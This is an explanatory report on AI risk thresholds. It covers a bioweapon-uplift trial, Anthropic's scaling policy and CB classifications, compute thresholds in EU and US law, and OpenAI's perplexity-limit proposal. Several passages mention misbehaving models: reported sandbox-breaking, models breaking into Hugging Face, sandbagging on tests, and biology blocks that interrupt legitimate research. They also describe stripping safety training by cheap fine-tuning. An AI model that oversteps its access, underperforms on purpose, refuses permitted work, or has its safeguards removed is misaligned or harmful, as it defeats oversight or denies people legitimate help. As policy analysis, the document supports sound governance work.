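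The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen out dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

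Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals and unlimited attempts, but no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main endpoint, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI access cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

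The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. Among all participants, none of the differences on the four tasks after the introductory one was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding and 55.3% of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

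Completion rates were too low to support much comparison, so the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical analysis that accounted for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI access multiplied the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Under the analysis's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the fact, it is weaker evidence than a preregistered endpoint. Partial progress also favored the AI group, a larger share of which completed each of 21 of the 22 monitored steps.

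The participants' records suggest why the gain was modest. The models could give useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but they often gave wrong answers when a task required specific sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture.

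### Why the result shows neither safety nor danger

The trial had little chance of detecting an effect, so its main result does not prove that the models did not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were much lower. If AI access had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected it only about 36% of the time. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, having a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 350 people in each group, even with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

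Even a larger trial would have tested only mid-2025 models used by beginners. A determined attacker could practise with the models for longer, or use software built to make them easier to use. When Anthropic assessed its novice threshold in 2025, it assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

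The estimate of 1.42 does not show danger either, because its interval includes 1, which would mean no help. The researchers also supplied the laboratory, left out acquiring materials, and simplified some of the tasks. Participants never had to combine the separate steps into one project. A person who did well in the trial might still be unable to set up a laboratory or complete the whole process alone.

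### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to decide how to handle Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the month before the trial began. Its policy used if-then commitments, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes as the original policy's central principle. The company called its packages of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic also committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level.

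Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests specified in advance. A revision that month required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold, so an unclear result now counted against the model.

A summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists uplift trials, expert red-teaming, knowledge questions and longer biology tasks. After these tests, Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 gave enough help to cross the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, but could not rule it out, so it released the model with those safeguards as a precaution.

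The safeguards include classifiers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who report ways around the protections, and stronger security against theft of the model's weights.

### The policy without the pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause, citing a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could become less safe. The company acknowledges that this has not yet happened, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

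The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models at the novice threshold. It promises to delay development or deployment only when it has a significant lead, or when all its close competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic has yet to match them. Both conditions apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines by their effect on AI research, so a model could cross every biological threshold without triggering a promised delay.

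Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Much of the policy's value to outsiders lay in that impression, since they could at least hold Anthropic to a stated rule.

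Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company can still pause when it chooses, and it later did. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. The decision shows that Anthropic will accept some delay even when it is not obliged to, but it gives little indication of what would make the company pause again.

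### CB-1 and CB-2

The current policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 is the novice threshold in the table. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of a type of specialist that may number only a few hundred worldwide.

Anthropic reworded CB-2 in May 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. On its face, though, the new wording sets a higher threshold. A model that saved an expert team months of work would clearly assist it, but might not be able to replace a leading specialist.

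In September 2026, Anthropic treated two new models as CB-1 but not CB-2. It was somewhat uncertain about the first, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. Three weeks later, it classified Claude Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly, and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1.

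Comparing a model with its predecessor is reasonable when the two are close in capability, but many modest gains can add up. The tests also have to be updated as models improve. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, three months before that model's release.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. The evidence included an exercise in which experts used the model on two research scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants in the first scenario and 14 of 16 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no report so far had scored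 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

This exercise used a much newer model than the novice trial, but it tested experts rather than novices. The time savings are estimates and opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above.

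Trained people are a practical concern, too. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording leaves open whether the scientists intended to make weapons.

### Acting when a threshold "cannot be ruled out"

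The case for precaution depends on how much worse it is to omit needed safeguards than to add unnecessary ones. Let p be the probability that a model is over the threshold, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the safeguards. Safeguards are worth adding when pH is greater than C. If H is a thousand times C, they are worth adding whenever p exceeds 0.1%. A developer can therefore be right to add safeguards even if it thinks the model is very unlikely to be over the threshold.

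Waiting for better evidence is also risky. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended, and OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models while it was running. A developer can later loosen safeguards that prove too strict, but cannot take back dangerous help a model has already given.

But precautionary blocks can interrupt legitimate work. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The company evidently thought most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. It continued to block areas such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

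Anthropic also limits how much its safeguards hinder legitimate research by releasing the same model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to another model, Opus 5. However, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 40% fewer biology blocks than in Fable 5.1.

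The objection to acting on "cannot be ruled out" is that it makes the threshold unfalsifiable. Some doubt always remains, because elicitation cannot establish the most a model could do. If any doubt is enough, no result could show that the safeguards are unnecessary, and the threshold no longer distinguishes one model from another. A company could instead act only on serious doubt, but it would then decide for itself what counts as serious. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because of its doubts, but its uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 was not enough to place that model at CB-2. The difference in safeguards was smaller than the difference in classification, because Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 and the public Fable models expanded biology safeguards.

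Anthropic ran into the same difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026, it admitted that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed this threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic responded under its new policy by putting less weight on whether a model is over or under a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. This approach may describe the evidence more honestly, but it gives critics even less to check.

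Precaution can be falsifiable if the developer sets a number in advance. For example, it could promise to keep the safeguards unless the upper end of a 95% interval for uplift falls below a stated factor. The interval for the 1.42 estimate ends at 2.62, so the developer would keep the safeguards if the threshold were a doubling of success, but could remove them if it were a tripling. A larger trial with a narrower interval could bring the upper end below a doubling. The developer would need new evidence for each generation of models, and would have to justify both the factor and the choice of participants. Anthropic's precaution with Opus 4 is justified under the doubling threshold, because Opus 4 was one of the models in the trial and the researchers could not rule out a doubling.

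## Training compute as the legal threshold

The company thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons depend on testing the model. Legislators in Europe and the United States needed to specify which models a law covers before anyone has tested them, so they chose training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

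### Why legislators chose compute

A developer has to book chips and electricity long before a large training run, so it knows before the model exists roughly how much compute it will use. The law can therefore require it to prepare while there is still time. Test results come later, sometimes only weeks before the planned release, when the developer has already paid for the training and wants to sell the product.

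Training compute is also less open to dispute than capability. People working from the same records should calculate nearly the same number of operations, even if they disagree over whether the model "significantly" helps a novice. A model can't lower its compute count by underperforming, as it might lower its score on a test. And because few companies can afford the largest training runs, a high threshold exempts universities and small firms without having to list them.

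Training compute is only loosely related to how dangerous an AI system is. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes rules for who may use which AI systems. It ranks training compute as the cheapest and least accurate indicator of capability, followed by benchmark scores, with tests for dangerous capabilities as the most expensive and most accurate.

### Estimating the compute of a training run

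The standard estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing the token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

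For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the estimate is

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 63% of the European threshold and about 6% of the American one. The developer would reach the European threshold by training the same model on about 24 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the American one.

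Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and their compute estimates should count only the parameters in use. For a model that uses 50 billion of its trillion parameters per token and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 9 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the European threshold.

A regulator can check the result against the hardware. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second, so they reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. A developer that ran this cluster for six months could not plausibly claim to have stayed below the European threshold of 10^25, unless it used the chips for something else.

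### The European presumption of systemic risk

EU law has two figures for training compute. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines. Training compute above this figure indicates that a model is general-purpose if it can also generate text, speech, images or video. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it that can only transcribe speech still doesn't count as general-purpose.

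The provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and classes it as posing systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models in this class.

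A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk despite the compute. The provider carries the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it weighs the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the European market once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model can thus come under the stricter rules partly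 because many people rely on it, while none of the company thresholds for cyber or biological harm take the number of users into account.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The American line

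The 10^26 figure entered American policy through President Biden's executive order of October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that size to the government and share the results of their safety tests, but it did not bar them from releasing models. It set a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office, as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* recounts, but state legislators kept the 10^26 figure.

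California's Senate Bill 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it before release and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report to the state on risks from their internal use of models.

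New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute threshold, and amendments in 2026 also set its revenue condition at $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will be stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

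The revenue condition measures who can afford to comply, and has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A well-funded start-up could train a model above 10^26 FLOP before it had many customers, and California would require little more from it than basic information and incident reports. Anthropic's proposed federal rules, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, would partly close this gap. They would apply to a developer of very large models if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The second condition would cover a start-up that spent that much on research but had no revenue.

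The table shows which duties apply at each level of compute, leaving aside designation by the Commission and successful rebuttals.

| Training compute (FLOP) | European Union | California, and New York from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 | Usually no duties for general-purpose models | None under these laws |
| 10^23 to 10^25 | Documentation, information for other companies, copyright policy, summary of training data | None under these laws |
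| 10^25 to 10^26 | The same, plus notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | None under these laws |
| Above 10^26 | No further duties | Published safety frameworks and risk assessments above $500 million in revenue; in California, basic information and incident reports from smaller developers too |

The model with 70 billion parameters falls in the second row. In Europe, its provider has to document it but does not have to test it for systemic risk, and the two American states require nothing. Other rules apply regardless of a model's size or training compute. The AI Act bans practices such as social scoring and has rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, though most of those rules have yet to take effect. Anyone harmed by a small model can still sue under ordinary liability law.

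California may soon extend its disclosure rules to cases in which developers lose control of a model. Governor Gavin Newsom proposed this change in an 85-page plan he presented in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The plan is also meant to ensure that organisations auditing AI companies assess the risks accurately. Legislators would have to turn its recommendations into law.

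### What the estimate leaves out

The usual estimate covers only the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six more. If the model with 70 billion parameters wrote and learned from 10 trillion tokens, that would add 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The law counts this compute, so the model would be above the European line, even though an outsider who knew only the number of parameters and the size of the original data would estimate that it was below.

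Neither the estimate nor the law counts the compute a model uses to reason when someone uses it. A model may write a million tokens of reasoning before it answers a hard question. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, that takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations, a tiny amount compared with its training, but it can let the model complete a task it would otherwise fail. A user who pays for longer reasoning therefore gets a more capable system with the same training compute.

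Distillation is a larger gap. A developer distils a model by training a small "student" on the output of a large "teacher". Suppose a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a student with 8 billion parameters. Training the student takes 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the lower European figure. Under the AI Act's recitals, generating synthetic training data counts too, which adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but the total is still less than a tenth of 10^25. Most of what the student can do may come from the compute used to train the teacher, possibly by another company. The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

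Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior using very little compute. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the 6.3 × 10^24 in the earlier example. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Removing a model's safeguards for $200 takes far less compute than that. Toh and Jain conclude that a regulator can learn little about later altered copies by evaluating the published model.

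Better algorithms make any fixed compute threshold less effective over time. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today could be matched in three years with 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. The Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation, and California's Department of Technology has to review the state's definitions every year from 2027 and recommend changes. Both can keep the thresholds current only if someone is measuring how fast algorithms improve.

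Compute can also overstate a model's ability. A developer might waste 10^26 operations on poor data and end up with a mediocre model. In Europe the developer could try to rebut the presumption, but the state laws have no such procedure, so a developer has the same duties for a weak model above the threshold as for a strong one.

### A first filter, or the whole test

These gaps are a good reason not to treat low compute as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to stop using compute altogether. A law based on tested capability still has to specify whose models need testing, and it can't select the dangerous ones without testing them first. A regulator can easily use compute to select models for testing, then base its decisions on the results.

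Toh and Jain say that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". In their scheme, high compute can move a system into a more restricted tier, but low compute cannot move it out if tests show that it is dangerous. European law comes fairly close to this, because the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. The state laws do not follow this approach. In California, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP has no duties under Senate Bill 53 even if every test shows that it can help a novice make a weapon, so the law uses compute both to select models for scrutiny and to judge whether they are dangerous.

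How high to set a compute threshold depends on what happens to the models above it. If they only have to be evaluated, a false alarm costs one evaluation, while a miss leaves a dangerous model unexamined, so the threshold should be low. If crossing it brings expensive duties, legislators have more reason to set it high. A small difference in training compute can then change what a developer is allowed to do. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a 2025 Senate bill would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and prohibit anyone from deploying such a system without complying, but a developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations could release its model freely.

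The case for replacing compute is that legislators care about what a model can do, and testers can now measure some of that directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. A distilled model that matched the best systems from less than a year earlier would be included, however little compute its training used. But a model drops out of the definition once the best systems are more than a year ahead of it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

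A threshold based on tested capability also needs tests that regulators and developers agree on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, or even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Under the framework, a government centre would develop these methods later, together with the companies it evaluates. The Institute's main worry is that Congress could override state laws before the tests exist, when the federal rules would not yet work.

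This objection counts strongly against abolishing the compute threshold now, but weakly against adding tests to it. Anthropic has suggested that a law identify frontier developers by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance in evaluations, revenue and research spending. How well this works would depend on how the conditions are joined. If a company has to meet all of them, it can still avoid the law through any gap in how compute is counted. If strong test results were enough by themselves, a distilled model's low compute would not exempt its developer.

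### Federal proposals and government hazard levels

As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law that sets a threshold for frontier models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that an executive order of 2 June directs agencies to develop a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The accord that the heads of several AI companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Democrats are likely to have difficulty passing new rules when they take control of Congress in 2027.

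The bills before Congress differ in what would trigger government action. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to review a covered model for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities before release. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, describes a bill that varies the duties by the size of the developer and would require the very largest to hire a government-licensed organisation to verify their safety measures. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable,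 near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This test is closer to a risk threshold than to a capability threshold, and the government would have to prove the risk case by case.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short policy document with no named author, makes a more ambitious proposal. It would have the government define a common scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the scale together and publish it within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the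 most advanced models, with full access to models and facilities, and would check the safeguards during development.

The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's four biosafety levels for laboratories that handle microbes. In both systems, people outside the facility have written down what each level of danger requires. The company frameworks have no such outside requirements. Under the proposal, a developer would no longer define "High" itself and then judge whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

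The Department of Energy uses the amount of radioactive material at a nuclear facility as a first filter, much as AI laws use training compute. It gives the facility a preliminary category by comparing the amount of each material on site with published quantities, and may then adjust the category for the form of the material and how it could escape. The amount of material is a better filter than compute because physicists can calculate the dose that a given release of plutonium would cause, whereas nobody can calculate the harm from 10^26 training operations.

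Biosafety levels are a closer match for models, since they depend on judgement about how easily a microbe spreads, how severe the disease is, whether a treatment exists, and what the laboratory plans to do with the microbe. But a model's hazard level would need frequent review, because a new tool or a few dollars of fine-tuning can change the model's abilities, while a known virus keeps roughly the same properties from year to year. Examiners already inside the company could do this review faster than a regulator that waited for a report, although they could not track copies of a model whose weights the developer had published.

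Six months is very little time to write such a scale, because the evaluation methods are far from agreed. The agencies could publish provisional levels and revise them as the tests improved, provided that a model without a clear result had to meet the stricter level in the meantime. They would also have to decide which companies develop "the most advanced AI models" and so receive examiners. The document does not specify how, and counting training compute is the quickest way to draw up the first list.

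## OpenAI's proposal to limit general capability by a perplexity score

Training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and tests of dangerous abilities come late and cover only the harms that testers anticipated. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a limit on general capability that developers could check during training. Developers would measure capability mainly by how well a model predicts text, and would agree not to pass a certain score until they could show they could monitor models beyond it.

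### The essay and the statement

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for the score in OpenAI's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. He wants developers to publish their scores and to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models before anyone uses them. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Developers would then agree on the next limit.

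Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, released a statement on 30 November, a few hours after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay on the same subject, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Altman and Brockman propose "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", even for a perfectly aligned system, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

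Altman and Brockman also propose that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The main condition for the first threshold would be monitorability, which is how reliably people or other software can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

The requirement to show safeguards is the usual if-then rule, applied to general capability instead of a specific harm. The limit relative to people is stricter, because a developer with excellent safeguards would still have to stop if its model were too far ahead of human ability. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons include no such limit.

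Perplexity is an awkward measure for a limit set relative to human ability. Altman and Brockman call it "our closest approximation of model IQ", but there is no obvious human score to compare it with. An expert programmer who had to give a probability for every next word in a stranger's code would probably do much worse than a model, and might still be the better programmer. If a person's ability includes what they can do with AI tools, the limit would also rise with each better tool.

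Neither text gives the first limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he also set no date. OpenAI has therefore proposed a way to write thresholds but has not yet set one that other developers could comply with or break.

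### What the score measures

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the model's average error in these predictions. For a text of N tokens, it is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the second after reading the first, and so on. A model that was always certain and always right would score 0. Perplexity itself is e^L, and e^(−L) is the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token.

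"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which a few bad predictions can lower a lot. Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a short line of code probabilities of 90%, 90%, 50% and 5%. The ordinary average is 59%, but the log-perplexity is 0.97, which corresponds to a typical probability of 38%. The 5% prediction accounts for about three quarters of the log-perplexity.

Pachocki reports perplexity scores on OpenAI's internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes this code as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of its training data. The table shows the abilities Pachocki associates with each score.

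| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.80 | About 45% or more | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of a kind OpenAI cannot predict |

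The percentages are based on the assumption that the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning. In base 2, 0.99 would correspond to 50%, 0.76 to 59% and 0.70 to 62%. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but he has not proposed that range as the limit.

A rise from 37% to 47% can reflect such a large change in ability because the difference compounds over a long text. On average, a model with a score of 0.76 gives a 100-token passage a probability about ten billion times higher than a model with a score of 0.99 does. Lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.70 would multiply that probability by another 400.

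### The argument for limiting general capability

Pachocki thinks a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Developers then use prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to draw those abilities out. If he is right, developers could use the pretraining score as a warning of abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which they cannot do with a list of named harms. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve, while OpenAI has used the same kind of score for years.

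Pachocki's urgency comes from what happened in mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, which began solving them one after another. He thinks the same could happen in research on pretraining as soon as 2027. Models would then find ways to make better models, which would find still more. He expects AI to speed up safety research too, but probably not by enough. AI-driven improvement of models has only partly begun. He attributes OpenAI's steep gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models.

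The link between scores and abilities is weaker than the table suggests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the scores, accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics but doubts that it shows cause and effect. OpenAI was improving many things at once, so abilities would have risen along with the score even if the score had little to do with them. The evidence also comes from just a few models at one company, which matched abilities to scores after seeing both.

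Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores. Pachocki admits much the same. Before OpenAI had a model at 0.76, nobody could have said whether 0.76 was safe, so a score cannot support an inability argument. Developers can still use a score to decide when to stop and examine a model, since one with a much better score than any before it may have new abilities.

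### Progress that leaves the score unchanged

Reasoning is the largest gap. Pachocki himself points out that it makes a model far more capable but leaves its log-perplexity the same.

A perplexity limit could miss much of the improvement in models. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own graph as showing that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. During that time, OpenAI's models improved almost entirely through reasoning and other training after pretraining, except for the larger GPT-4.5. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have treated the models from this period as roughly the same. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

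A limit set at the scores where OpenAI noticed dangerous abilities could also have come too late. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, reported that his company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (the model after pretraining). If Sol's score was also about 0.82, a limit at 0.80 would have allowed it. Yet OpenAI rated Sol High in cybersecurity, and it was reportedly one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July.

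Microsoft's result offers a way to test Pachocki's theory. If two companies took base models with nearly the same score and trained them further in the same way, the finished models should have similar abilities. Large differences would mean that the score is too crude to base a common limit on.

A company that reached the limit could put its remaining compute into reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools, and keep building more capable systems without improving its perplexity score. The limit might still slow progress if pretraining caps what those methods can achieve, but nobody knows where that cap is.

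A compute threshold can miss gains from better algorithms and many of those from distillation, but these gains would appear in a model's log-perplexity. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, considers perplexity much better than compute alone for limiting the pace of progress, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Developers can also check the score during training and forecast it from smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so they could stop before a model reached the limit.

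### Comparing one developer with another

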